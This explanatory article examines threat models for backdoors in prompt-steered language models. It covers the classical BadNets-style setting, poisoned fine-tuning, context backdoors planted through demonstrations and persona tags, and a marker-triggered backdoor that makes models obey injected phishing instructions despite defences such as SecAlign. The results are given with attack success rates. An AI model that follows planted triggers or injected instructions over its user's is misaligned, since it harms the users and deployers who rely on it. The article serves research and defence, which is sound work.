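# Backdoor threat models for models steered by prompts: where the classical assumptions fail and how to specify new ones

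## Backdoors, prompts and threat models

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a planted rule that makes the model do what an attacker wants when a chosen condition, called the trigger, holds, and behave normally otherwise. The trigger can be a word, a writing style, a topic or a date. Researchers developed the idea on image classifiers, in papers such as BadNets (2017), and each of those classifiers had a single task. A large language model has no fixed task. Users give it instructions in text each time they use it, so the same model may sort film reviews and later translate German. Anyone who plants or looks for a backdoor in such a model therefore has to account for text that other people will write later.

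### A small example

Suppose a classifier labels film reviews "positive" or "negative", and someone has trained it to answer "negative" whenever a review contains the word "Instance", however warm the rest is. *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) uses this trigger in its opening illustration.

Two numbers describe how well such a backdoor works. The first is clean accuracy, the classifier's accuracy on reviews without the trigger. Suppose the test set holds 1,000 reviews, 500 positive and 500 negative. If the backdoored classifier labels 900 of them correctly, its clean accuracy is 90%. If a version without the backdoor also gets 900 right, a buyer who checks only accuracy has no reason to suspect a backdoor.

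The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. If "Instance" is added to each of the 500 positive reviews and the model labels 480 of them negative, the ASR is 96%. Negative reviews are excluded because "negative" is already the right answer for them. A classifier with no backdoor that is 90% accurate on both positive and negative reviews, and unaffected by the added word, would still label 50 of the 500 triggered positive reviews negative, for an apparent ASR of 10%. Counting all 1,000 triggered reviews would raise its ASR to 50%, from 50 mistakes and 450 correct answers. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the rate for an unmodified model. Kandpal and colleagues write their formal criterion over all examples of the task, but they measure the rate on examples outside the target class (the label the attacker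 wants) and report the change from the unmodified model beside each figure.

Attackers usually plant the rule by poisoning, which means tampering with a model's data or parameters during training. They can do this with little effort through fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a smaller, more specific dataset. A mixture of ordinary reviews and triggered reviews labelled "negative" can be enough to teach the model the rule. Because the rule is then stored in the model's parameters, or weights, this is called a weight backdoor.

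Language models give attackers a second route, the context backdoor. An attacker who can write part of the text that the model reads can put the rule there, for instance in worked examples where the trigger always accompanies a wrong answer, without changing the weights. *Critical-CoT* (2026), a paper on defending models that reason step by step, includes both routes in its threat model. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoors, also counts learning from the context as a way in, alongside pretraining and the later stages of training. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, defines backdoor poisoning more narrowly as an attack on training, which excludes context backdoors. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but it matters to defenders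 because inspecting the weights cannot reveal a rule that exists only in the context.

### What a threat model is for

A threat model states who attacks, what they control and know, what they want, and what the defender can see and do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the main reason for writing one, which is that without it a security claim is often either impossible to refute or trivially false. The claim "This classifier is safe from backdoors" has this defect. No experiment could contradict a loose reading of it, and the literal reading is false because an attacker could overwrite the weights before release. A testable claim would be "An attacker who controls 1% of the training reviews, and who knows the training method, cannot push the ASR above 15%", since a single attack that exceeds 15% within those limits would refute it.

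Carlini and colleagues wrote about adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters at test time to cause errors. They explicitly excluded backdoors, but their argument applies to backdoors too. They divide a threat model into the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For backdoors, it helps to add the defender as a fourth part.

- The attacker's access is what the attacker can change or query. In the example, it covers some of the training reviews and the means to get "Instance" into a review later on. Vassilev and colleagues point out that, among attacks on predictive models, only backdoor attacks require control of both training and test data.
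- The attacker's knowledge runs from full knowledge of the model and its parameters (white-box) to little or none (black-box), with gray-box cases between. Carlini and colleagues advise assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. A defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and hard to extract, such as a random number drawn afresh at each use.
- The attacker's goal in the example is narrow: turn positive reviews into negative ones when the trigger is present, and leave everything else alone. An attacker content with any wrong answer, on any input, has a different goal and needs a different measure of success.
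- The defender's means are what the defender can inspect and change. A company that downloads the classifier can examine its weights and retrain it. A company that rents access over the internet can only send in reviews and look at the answers.

The term "white-box" is of little use unless the reader knows who has access and to what, because authors use it differently. Carlini and colleagues use it for an attacker who knows the model completely. Kandpal and colleagues also apply it to a defender who holds the weights. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) classifies most backdoor attacks on language models as white-box because the attacker needs access to training or fine-tuning data.

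*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, notes that attack success rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model and cannot be compared directly across threat models. Suppose one attacker retrained the whole classifier and another added ten reviews to a public dataset. If both reach 96%, the second result is far more worrying. Carlini and colleagues similarly ask people who attack defences to stay within each defence's stated threat model. An attack outside it may be useful research, but it does not break the defence.

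### How a context gives a model its task

A language model takes a text and gives a score to every token, meaning a word or piece of a word, that might come next. To make it classify reviews, one writes a text whose natural continuation is the label:

```
Review: The plot drags. Sentiment: Negative
Review: A joy to watch. Sentiment: Positive
Review: I laughed all evening. Sentiment:
```

A competent model scores "Positive" above "Negative" at the end of the third line. The first two lines are demonstrations, which are examples that show the model the task. In-context learning means doing a task from instructions or examples like these, without changing the weights. If the three lines held German sentences with English translations instead, the model would translate with the same weights.

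Kandpal and colleagues put the choices behind such a prompt into notation. A task $T$ consists of pairs $(x, y)$, where $x$ is a text and $y$ its class, from a set of classes $Y$. The person who writes the prompt chooses:

- a prompt format function $p$, which arranges a text and a label token into a string (above, the pattern "Review: … Sentiment: …");
- a label function $l$, which assigns each class a token (above, "Negative" for class 0 and "Positive" for class 1);
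- a set of $k$ context examples $(x_c^{(i)}, y_c^{(i)})$, the demonstrations (above, $k = 2$).

Applying $l$ and $p$ to each context example and then to the test text, with the last label left blank, and joining the results gives the assembled prompt, here written $s$:

$$s = p\big(x_c^{(1)}, l(y_c^{(1)})\big) \;\cdots\; p\big(x_c^{(k)}, l(y_c^{(k)})\big)\; p(x, \_)$$

Let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters and $h_\theta(v \mid s)$ for its score for token $v$ as the next token after $s$. The predicted class is then

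$$F_\theta(x;\, p, l, \mathbf{x}_c, \mathbf{y}_c) = \arg\max_{y \in Y} \; h_\theta\big(l(y) \mid s\big)$$

where the bold letters collect the texts and classes of the context examples. In words, the prediction is the class whose label token is the likeliest to follow the assembled prompt. Only the label tokens compete. If the model's top-scoring continuation is "Mixed", the formula ignores it and picks the better of "Positive" and "Negative". The notation therefore suits classification, and it fits less well where a model writes a page of free text.

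An ordinary trained classifier is a function of $x$ alone. Here the answer also depends on everything to the right of the semicolon, which can vary widely. Kandpal and colleagues wrote twelve further prompts for sentiment alone. In one, the labels are "0" and "5", as star ratings. In another, the model completes a sentence about whether the reviewer would recommend the film, and the labels are "no" and "yes". Even without a backdoor, a model's accuracy changes with the format, the label words and the order of the examples. To reduce this effect, they rescale the scores using the model's predictions for an input with no content, such as "N/A". Clean accuracy and ASR therefore depend on the prompt as well as the model.

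### Who writes the context

One person could have written the three-line prompt above, but today's contexts are longer and have more writers. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines context as the set of tokens included when sampling from a model. These include system prompts, tools, examples, message history, external data and notes from earlier work. A segment is one part of the context with one writer.

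| Segment | Usual writer |
|---|---|
| Provider's system message | The company that runs the model |
| Application's system prompt | The developer of the application |
| Tool descriptions | The developer, or the publisher of the tool |
| Demonstrations | The developer, sometimes the user |
| Conversation history: user turns | The user |
| Conversation history: model turns and reasoning | The model |
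| Retrieved text | The authors of the web pages, files or database entries |
| Tool output | A program, often passing on other people's text |
| Memory notes and summaries | The model, from material in earlier contexts |
| Current query | The user, or a program acting for one |

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions for one application, normally placed before the rest of the model's input. Vassilev and colleagues use the term whether the model's developer or the application's designer wrote the instructions. But in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, only OpenAI writes "system" messages, and application builders write "developer" messages.

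A chat template is the fixed format that turns a list of messages into the single sequence of tokens the model receives, marking where each message begins and what role it has. In OpenAI's *harmony response format*, for example, the roles also determine which instruction takes priority in a conflict, in the order system, developer, user, assistant, tool.

A role label does not prove who wrote the message, though. According to OpenAI, developers may send "assistant" messages that the model never produced, and the user role also serves as a catch-all for data. Under the *Model Spec*, tool output and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it, but OpenAI acknowledges there that its production models do not yet fully follow the specification. Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses of language-model applications to the use of a single channel for instructions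 and data. Prompt injection exploits this by using untrusted text to override a more trusted writer's instructions, and it needs no hidden trigger.

Few people see the whole context. Users may not know that developer messages exist. Developers may not know what the provider's system messages contain, and they may not receive the model's hidden reasoning. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long, the software shortens it, and the user may not know which parts the model can still read. This limits the defender's means, because a user who suspects a trigger may be unable to see the part of the context that contains it.

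The writer of a segment is not always the source of its content. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the model summarises a message history that nears the length limit, then continues working from the summary and the five most recently accessed files. Although the model writes the summary, a sentence in it may come from a web page that a stranger wrote and a tool fetched hours earlier. A threat model therefore has to trace where text came from as well as who wrote the segment.

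## What the classical threat model assumes

Researchers first studied backdoors in image classifiers, which did not have contexts with many writers. The threat model in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) needed only two parties, a user who wants a neural network for some task and a trainer who supplies it. Training such a network could take weeks on many processors, so users often paid a cloud company to do it or downloaded a network that someone else had trained. Either way, a malicious trainer could supply a network with a backdoor.

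### The user's test and the attacker's aim

When the user outsources training, the user fixes the architecture (the number of layers, their sizes and so on) and the trainer returns the parameters. The user does not fully trust the trainer, and so keeps back a validation set, a collection of labelled examples that the trainer never sees. Write $F_{\Theta'}$ for the network with the returned parameters $\Theta'$, and $\mathcal{A}$ for accuracy. The user accepts the network only if

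$$\mathcal{A}(F_{\Theta'}, D_{valid}) \geq a^*$$

The threshold $a^*$ can come from the user's knowledge of the field, from a simpler model trained in-house, or from a contract. A malicious trainer controls everything except the architecture and the validation set, and may add mislabelled examples, change the training settings or write the parameters by hand.

Two functions describe what this attacker wants. The predicate $\mathcal{P}$ takes an input and returns 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The function $l$ takes an input and returns the label that the attacker wants for it. Write $C_{adv}(x)$ for the class that the backdoored network scores highest on $x$, and $C_{hon}(x)$ for the class that an honestly trained network scores highest. The attacker wants two things of every triggered input:

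$$C_{adv}(x) = l(x) \quad \text{and} \quad C_{hon}(x) \neq l(x)$$

In words, the network gives the attacker's label on every triggered input, and an honestly trained network would have given a different one. For the film-review classifier, $\mathcal{P}(x) = 1$ when the review contains "Instance", and $l(x)$ is always "negative". Taken literally, the second condition fails on reviews that are negative anyway. The attack success rate excludes those reviews.

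The threat model uses two standards of good behaviour, which can differ. The user compares the network's accuracy with $a^*$, while the attacker's goal is defined relative to an honestly trained network, which the user never has. Gu and colleagues first say that the backdoor should not reduce validation accuracy, then formalise this as the weaker condition that accuracy stays at or above $a^*$. If an honest network would reach 90% and the user asks for 85%, the backdoored network can be five points less accurate and still pass.

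### Digits and traffic signs

The first experiments used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A network trained on clean data was 99.5% accurate on it. The trigger was a single bright pixel or a small bright pattern in the bottom right corner. Gu and colleagues checked that this corner was dark in every clean image, so none of them could set off the backdoor.

They used the single-pixel trigger to try all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above the honest network's, and at most 0.09% of triggered images did not get the attacker's label. They also trained a network to label each triggered digit as the next one up, so that a 3 became a 4. It failed to give the attacker's label on 0.56% of triggered images, and its clean error was 0.48%, against 0.50% for the honest network. Here $l$ depends on what the image shows,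 so the network has to recognise the digit before it can give the attacker's label.

The traffic-sign experiments used 8,612 American road images and three classes: stop, speed-limit and warning signs. The trigger was a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note stuck to the sign. The attack was meant to make the network classify stop signs with a trigger as speed-limit signs.

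| Network | Average clean accuracy | Clean accuracy on speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | not reported |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

All three attacks work, but the results in the third column are worse for the attacker than those in the second. The bomb network's accuracy drops by less than three points on average but by twelve on speed-limit signs. A user who set $a^*$ at 87% would accept the network, but not if they also required 80% accuracy on each class.

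In another version, the attacker wanted the network to give any wrong label to signs with the yellow square. Accuracy fell to 1.3% on signs with the square and to an average of 86.4% on clean signs. The square also lowered the accuracy of a network without the backdoor, from 90.0% to 82.0%, so the backdoor doesn't account for the whole drop on signs with the square. Gu and colleagues also photographed one real stop sign with a Post-it note stuck to it, and the backdoored network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

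### When the user changes the task

The other scenario in *BadNets* is transfer learning, in which a user downloads a trained network and partly retrains it for a related task. Before retraining, the user can test the download on a public or private validation set. The new task may have a different number of classes, so the attacker cannot choose a target label $l$ in advance, and the definition omits it. The attacker only wants the retrained network to score well on clean inputs for the new task and to answer triggered inputs differently from a network retrained from an honest download.

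Gu and colleagues tested this by retraining the American sign network on Swedish signs, which have five categories. They kept the convolutional layers, the early layers that pick out visual features, and retrained the remaining three layers from scratch on clean images. Some neurons in the last convolutional layer responded only to the trigger, and still did in the Swedish network. The Swedish network's accuracy was 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on triggered ones, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a Swedish network built from an American network without the backdoor.

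The backdoor survived, but in a weak form. If one network classifies 70.2% of triggered images correctly and the other 61.6%, they must give the same correct answer on at least 31.8%, so the attack fell well short of its formal aim. The abstract of *BadNets* reports a larger drop, 25% on average, which matches a version in which Gu and colleagues amplified the trigger-sensitive neurons twentyfold. That version reduced triggered accuracy to 45.1%, but it also reduced clean accuracy to 68.3%, which a user with a strict threshold might notice.

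### Weaker attackers and later entry points

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumes a much weaker attacker than one who runs the whole training process. This attacker can only slip a few labelled samples into the training data, and has no knowledge of the model or the other data. The motivating case is an insider on a data-collection team who wants a face-recognition system to let the wrong person through a door.

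Their system had to distinguish 1,283 people in a dataset of around 600,000 images. Adding five samples was enough to make it recognise one particular face as someone else. This attack succeeded in all ten repetitions, and accuracy on clean images stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%, compared with 97.83% for the unpoisoned model. A trigger that works on any face, such as a pair of glasses, needed more samples. With one pair of sunglasses, 57 samples gave a success rate of about 90%. The often-quoted figure of around 50 samples depends on the trigger. With large black-framed glasses, blended faintly into the training images to escape notice, 57 samples gave a success rate of 7.25%.

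Chen and colleagues also measured how often a wrong trigger, such as a different pair of glasses, activated the backdoor, and found that it never did. Clean accuracy and ASR don't measure this, because a network that reacts to all glasses could score well on both if few people in the clean test set wear any.

Results varied by person when people wore real glasses in front of a camera. Five friends each posed from five angles. The sunglasses triggered the backdoor in every photograph of two of them after 40 poisoned samples, but the success rate for the other three stayed below 100% even after 200.

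*Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018) moved the attack to after the original training. Its attacker downloads a published network, retrains part of it and publishes the result, without seeing the original training or test data. This takes minutes to hours. The attacker has less freedom in choosing the trigger, because its content has to be computed from the network. An arbitrary logo hardly worked. Across five networks, the attack added 2.35% to the test error on average, and the altered networks gave the attacker's output on 96.58% of the original data when the trigger was stamped on it. Four of the networks did recognition or classification tasks. The fifth drove a simulated car, and the attacker wanted it to run off the road, which is closer to a behaviour than to a class.

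*Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020) extended the transfer scenario to language. The attacker tampers with the weights of a pretrained language model so that a backdoor survives the victim's fine-tuning. One experiment used company names as triggers and tied them to positive sentiment, so that a firm could bias sentiment classifiers in its own favour. Unlike the attacker in the Swedish experiment, this one wants a particular answer, and so has to guess that the victim will build a sentiment classifier. People who write about the company will type the trigger themselves, so the attacker need not alter any input, whereas a bright pixel has to be added to a corner that is always dark.

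These results come from models that are small by today's standards, but backdoors have persisted in later attacks too. Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy for NIST (2025) cites backdoors in pretrained generative models that persisted through users' fine-tuning, and others that persisted through additional safety training.

### Five assumptions

The threat model now called classical combines what Gu and colleagues wrote with conventions that formed later. Five of its assumptions matter most for models that take their task from a prompt.

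1. The attacker's access to the model ends before deployment. In *BadNets* the trainer hands over the parameters and has no further part in how the user runs the network. Access to the inputs is another matter, since somebody has to put the sticker on the sign, and Chen and colleagues explicitly let their attacker prepare triggered inputs at test time. Most later work on classifiers kept this division between tampering with the model first and supplying the trigger afterwards. It does not suit systems that go on learning. In federated learning, where many participants keep sending updates to a shared model, most backdoors fade if the attacker's machines stop taking part regularly, according to NIST. The real poisoning incidents in the same taxonomy, which include Microsoft's Tay chatbot and Gmail's spam filter, also involved data that attackers supplied after release, though these were not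 backdoors.

2. The trigger is a property of the test input. The 2017 definition is broad here, because $\mathcal{P}$ can be any yes-or-no function of the whole input. Practice was narrower. A year later, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) described the trigger simply as "present in the input", and experimenters usually added something visible. Cheng, Liu and colleagues, in *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification*, note that many attacks use patches, objects or simple transformations such as photo filters. Defences inherited the habit: most of those that NIST reviews were built for image classifiers and fixed trigger patterns. With a language model one could let $x$ stand for the entire prompt, though it is less clear that $\mathcal{P}$ then still describes something the attacker can plan for.

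3. The target is a class in a fixed label set. This is true of $l$ in the outsourced scenario, where the user's task has $M$ classes and $l$ picks one of them. But $l$ may pick a different class for each input, as it does when every digit moves up by one, and the transfer scenario has no $l$ at all. The single target class is a later simplification. Chen and colleagues define their attacker by one label $y^t$, and in the face-recognition attack by Liu, Ma and colleagues every stamped face becomes the same person. NIST's summary of *BadNets* likewise has every triggered image go to "the target class", which describes only some of the attacks in the paper.

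4. There is one task and one inference procedure. The user feeds $x$ to the network and takes the highest-scoring class. Gu and colleagues do let the user change the task in the transfer scenario, but only by retraining, and the finished network again does one thing in one way. Later authors mostly carried this over without comment, since for an image classifier there was nothing to comment on. Kandpal and colleagues made it their main objection to using the model for in-context learning, where the user can change the task without touching the weights.

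5. A validation set defines normal behaviour. In 2017 this was the user's acceptance test, and $a^*$ was the user's choice. Later papers usually turned it into a comparison, with the backdoored model's clean accuracy beside that of an unmodified one. Both versions depend on the test examples resembling what the model will meet in use, and on their containing few or no triggers. A single average can also hide a local loss, as it did for the speed-limit signs. For a model with many possible prompts, the user has to decide which prompts belong in the test before the word "normal" has a definite meaning.

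### The short form today

Much of the 2017 apparatus has dropped out of everyday use. What remains is a short form: take an input, add a trigger, and the model gives the attacker's output. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, apply it to large language models. They write $x$ for the prompt, $t$ for the trigger and $g(x,t)$ for the prompt after the trigger has been applied. The attacker builds a poisoned dataset

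$$D_{poison} = \{(g(x_j, t),\, y_j^*)\}_{j=1}^{N_p}$$

in which $y_j^*$ is the response that the attacker wants for prompt $j$, and the victim trains on this together with clean data. Besides words and writing styles, they test sentence structures as triggers.

This is looser than the classifier version in that each prompt has its own target output $y_j^*$. Iwahana and colleagues mainly study jailbreak backdoors, in which the trigger makes a model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Their ASR is the share of 99 triggered harmful requests that the model does not refuse. They detect refusals by matching keywords, so an evasive or useless answer can count as a success for the attacker.

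The rest of the old threat model is intact. The trigger is something applied to $x$, and the notation doesn't distinguish a system prompt from a user's query, or one writer from another. All the evaluations use a single prompt template, so the inference procedure is fixed even though people run these models in many different ways. Normal behaviour is again defined by a test score, now the average helpfulness rating, out of ten, that GPT-4o gives the model's answers on a standard benchmark. The paper tests whether a defender can weaken an unknown backdoor by planting a known one and then training it away, and these choices are acceptable for that purpose. But a low ASR in these tests doesn't show what the same trigger would do under another template.

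The chapter on predictive models in NIST's taxonomy describes backdoor poisoning as an attack that makes a model misclassify samples containing a trigger. The glossary uses a broader description, "an adversary-selected behaviour" in response to inputs that follow a backdoor pattern, which it defines as a transformation or insertion applied to a data sample. This description no longer requires a fixed label set, but it still requires the trigger to be in the input.

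The taxonomy is also inconsistent about generative models. It classes a planted phrase that unlocks harmful answers as a backdoor, but for a planted phrase that makes a model summarise badly, it refers the reader to targeted poisoning, a term its glossary reserves for attacks on a small number of chosen samples. Both fit the glossary's definition of backdoor poisoning, so anyone comparing studies under these headings has to check what the attacker controlled and what triggered the behaviour.

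## What makes a backdoor prompt-dependent

To describe an attack that works through a prompt, it is more useful to state where the conditional rule is and what activates it than to use NIST's headings, which give little information about such attacks.

The rule can be in the weights (a weight backdoor), in the context (a context backdoor) or in the software that assembles the context. Suppose a program adds the sentence "The answer is negative" to the prompt whenever a review contains "Instance". The condition is then in the program's code, and the prompt contains the added sentence for some reviews but never the conditional rule. A chat template is a small program too, so it can hold such a rule.

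What activates the rule can be a property of the test input alone, of the text around it, or of the two in combination. Write $q$ for the test input (here, the review) and $c$ for the rest of the context, and let $A(c,q)$ be 1 if the backdoor changes the model's behaviour and 0 if it does not. A backdoor is prompt-dependent over a set of contexts $\mathcal{C}$ if

$$A(c, q) \neq A(c', q) \quad \text{for some } c, c' \in \mathcal{C} \text{ and some } q$$

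A backdoor is prompt-dependent if, for some test input, it is active in one context and inactive in another, or is active in both but makes the model do different things in each.

This definition requires a stated set $\mathcal{C}$. The "Instance" backdoor is prompt-dependent if $\mathcal{C}$ includes a request to translate the review and the model translates it correctly. If $\mathcal{C}$ contains only a single sentiment template, the backdoor depends on the review alone, and the model is in effect an ordinary classifier. A backdoor whose rule is in the context or the software is prompt-dependent whenever $\mathcal{C}$ includes a context without the attacker's text. The remaining case is the classical backdoor, a rule in the weights that the test input activates by itself.

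Sources disagree about whether a backdoor must be in the model itself. *Patcher* (2026), a paper on repairing backdoored language models, distinguishes backdoors from jailbreaks on the ground that a backdoor is in the parameters, and NIST's glossary defines a trojan as a malicious modification to a model. Under either definition, a context backdoor would not count as a backdoor. But *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) uses "prompt-induced backdoor" for a rule that an attacker writes into a system prompt through instructions and examples, where neither the deployer nor the user can see it. *Unreal Thinking* (2026) defines a backdoor by "the conditional redirection of model behavior under an attacker-controlled condition". That wording fits a rule in any of the three places, although the paper studies changes to the model.

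### A four-cell test

The following thought experiment locates the rule. It is original here and does not come from a published paper.

The test pairs the suspect weights and an honest reference model of similar ability with both the suspect context and a clean context that sets the same task. In each of the four combinations, or cells, the model classifies the same positive reviews twice, once with "Instance" added and once without. The trigger effect is the number of percentage points the word adds to the share of "negative" answers. If the model answers "negative" to 96% of the reviews with the word and 10% without it, the trigger effect is 86 points. The table shows idealised results.

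| What the attacker planted | Honest weights, clean context | Honest weights, suspect context | Suspect weights, clean context | Suspect weights, suspect context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight backdoor | 0 | 0 | 86 | 86 |
| Context backdoor | 0 | 86 | 0 | 86 |
| Backdoor that needs both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 86 |
| A full backdoor in each | 0 | 86 | 86 | 86 |
| Nothing | 86 | 86 | 86 | 86 |

In the last row the word changes the answer even when everything is honest. The attacker has found a weakness that was already there.

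Each cell needs two runs, one with the trigger and one without, because a context can also force the attacker's answer unconditionally. If a suspect system prompt contains "always answer negative", the model may answer "negative" to nearly every review. Adding the trigger word "Instance" then makes no difference, so the prompt holds no conditional rule. The same comparison helps find a rule in the software that assembles the prompts. A tester who copies out a finished prompt that already contains "The answer is negative" will see a high rate of negative answers and no trigger effect. The next step is to give the software reviews with and without "Instance" and compare the prompts it assembles.

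The test gives a definite meaning to the claim that a backdoor is "in the model" or "in the prompt", but it is poorly suited to finding backdoors. The tester must already know the trigger and have clean weights, which the user in *BadNets* never had. A customer who reaches a model over the internet cannot swap its weights. Choosing a clean context also takes judgement, since deleting suspect demonstrations may leave the task unclear.

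### A persona behind a tag

Language models can take on a persona from facts in the context. Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave models harmless biographical facts about Adolf Hitler, phrased as his answers to questions (*In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, a forum post from a 2026 research programme). About six facts were enough to make Llama 3.3 70B identify as Hitler half the time. Another model scored its answers to five unrelated questions for alignment, and the average also fell, from about 92 out of 100 to about 53. On a broader set of 38 questions, the average fell less, from about 91 to 74.

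So far there is no condition, so there is no backdoor. Berczi and colleagues then mixed Hitler facts with an equal number of ordinary assistant answers and put formatting tags around only the Hitler facts. When the question also had tags, the model identified as Hitler almost 100% of the time. Without tags, it stayed closer to the ordinary assistant. When they moved the tags to the assistant answers, the pattern reversed, so the tags are unlikely to produce the persona by themselves.

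The weights never contained a backdoor, so the rule was in the context. This is a context backdoor if an attacker wrote the examples and somebody else relies on the model. If a user writes the same examples to play a game, the mechanism is identical, but there is no attacker and the user knows the rule.

Whether the model is only playing a part doesn't affect the classification, because a backdoor is defined by behaviour. A reader of the post tried a similar set-up and found that Llama often remarked that someone seemed to be assembling a profile. Berczi and colleagues replied that they had seen the same thing and that persona induction through context "is largely role-play". *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) supports this view. It found that models adopted a persona's identity in 100% of tests with a system prompt, while internal measures of what a model represents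 as true did not shift to match. The remarks do affect how well the attack works, since a model that comments on the set-up is not giving the attacker's answer. The method also has a narrow range. It failed with facts about German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, even with 90 examples, and Berczi and colleagues suggest that it needs a persona already prominent in the training data.

They also put the rule in the weights, following *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, which had found that narrow fine-tuning can produce backdoors by generalisation. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to adopt the persona only behind a tag, and it did so 60% of the time. When the context also included ordinary assistant answers, the rate fell to 0% if those answers had tags around them and rose to 72% if they didn't. If each figure comes from 100 responses, as the main ones do, the rise could be chance, but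 the drop could not. The same weights and the same tagged question therefore gave different behaviour in different contexts, which makes this weight backdoor prompt-dependent too.

### A model that obeys marked instructions

*Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines a backdoor with prompt injection. Its threat model divides each input into the user's instruction and data, such as a retrieved web page. The attacker poisons a small part of the training data for instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow instructions, but doesn't control the training algorithm or how anyone runs the model. Later, the attacker places an instruction and a secret marker in the data portion of an input. The attacker wants the model to follow the planted instruction and ignore the user's when both the planted instruction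 and the marker are present, and to do what the user asked on every other input.

They poisoned 2% of 100,000 training examples for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They then applied defences such as SecAlign, which trains a model to prefer the user's instruction over any in the data. In one test, the injected instruction was to output a phishing address. The table compares the bare instruction with the marked one.

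| Model | Bare, no defence | Marked, no defence | Bare, after SecAlign | Marked, after SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 96.2% | 100% | 0.4% | 97.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.8% | 100% | 0.4% | 97.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 25.8% | 100% | 0.0% | 98.2% |

On undefended Qwen2, the marker adds less than four points because the model already follows almost any injected instruction. The marker matters much more after SecAlign, when no ordinary injection in the comparison succeeds more than 0.4% of the time.

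The results vary more than the title suggests. When the injected instruction asked for a password from the system prompt, the marked version succeeded 63.5% of the time on Mistral defended with SecAlign, compared with 54.8% for the unmarked version. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, success on the phishing test fell to about 70% on Qwen2, and StruQ, a related defence, cut it to about 7%.

The condition ("obey marked text") is in the weights, but the attacker chooses the instruction later and puts it in the context. In the four-cell test, the marker counts as the trigger and the injected instruction as the suspect context. A trigger effect should appear only where both the weights and the context are suspect, since a marker with no instruction beside it gives the model nothing to obey. Chen and colleagues report no results for marked instructions on weights without the poisoned training, so one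 cell is empty. Still, the jump after SecAlign is hard to explain without the planted rule. This is a backdoor whose activation and effect both depend on the prompt.

### Injections, jailbreaks and quirks

A prompt injection creates a context backdoor when it plants a conditional rule. For example, a web page might tell a summarising model to recommend a product only when the user asks about headphones. The injection is then the method of delivering the backdoor. If the page simply tells the model to recommend the product, it is an ordinary prompt injection and not a backdoor, because the command has no further condition to hide.

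Jailbreaks fall outside the definition for a different reason. NIST defines a jailbreak as an attack in which a system's own user tries to get around restrictions on its outputs. Some jailbreaks depend on an exact string of characters and so resemble triggers, but the string works because of a weakness that training left in the model and nobody planted. In the four-cell test, such a string would succeed with honest weights and a clean context, as in the last row of the first table.

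A jailbreak backdoor has the same effect as a jailbreak, but only after someone has tampered with the model. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026), on attacks through reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers, notes that such a trigger can draw out responses to many different questions, whereas a traditional backdoor produces one fixed prediction. Testing the same string on an untampered model helps distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary jailbreak. If the string works 30% of the time on the untampered model and 95% on the suspect one, only the difference is evidence of tampering.

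Unintended quirks are harder to separate from backdoors by experiment. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) cites a case, reported by OpenAI, in which a quirk that developers had trained into one persona surfaced throughout a deployed model. In the attack in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), an adversary poisons the tuning data so that the model slants its answers about a chosen topic. A tester might find that both models behave oddly on one subject in a way that honest weights do not. The four-cell test would then put both rules in the weights, but only the second is a backdoor, because somebody chose its condition and behaviour to mislead the model's users. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as the training data and records of who supplied it.

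The definition therefore depends on whether someone intended the behaviour, which a defender may never learn. This hardly matters for repair, since a company would want to remove the behaviour whether it was planted or accidental. It matters for a threat model because an adversary who wants to keep a bias in place may adapt to the defence, while an accidental bias has no adversary to do so. Developers also tie behaviour to context on purpose. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* describes fine-tuning under a fixed system prompt as standard practice, and a model that changes its manner under that prompt is doing what its developer openly intended.

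### Does the classical model really fail?

The case against using the classical threat model for these systems has four premises.

1. A threat model has to establish what the attacker controls, which inputs count when measuring success, and what normal behaviour is.
2. The classical model leaves much of this implicit, because the user has one task and runs the network in one way.
3. A model steered by prompts takes its task from a context with several writers, and the attacker usually controls only some of it.
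4. The same test input can activate a backdoor in one context and not in another.

The user of a prompted model therefore can't use a claim in classical form, such as "triggered inputs get the attacker's answer 96% of the time", to judge how exposed they are.

The first premise follows from what a threat model is for. The second is a claim about how people used the classical model, and Kandpal and colleagues based their objection on that claim.

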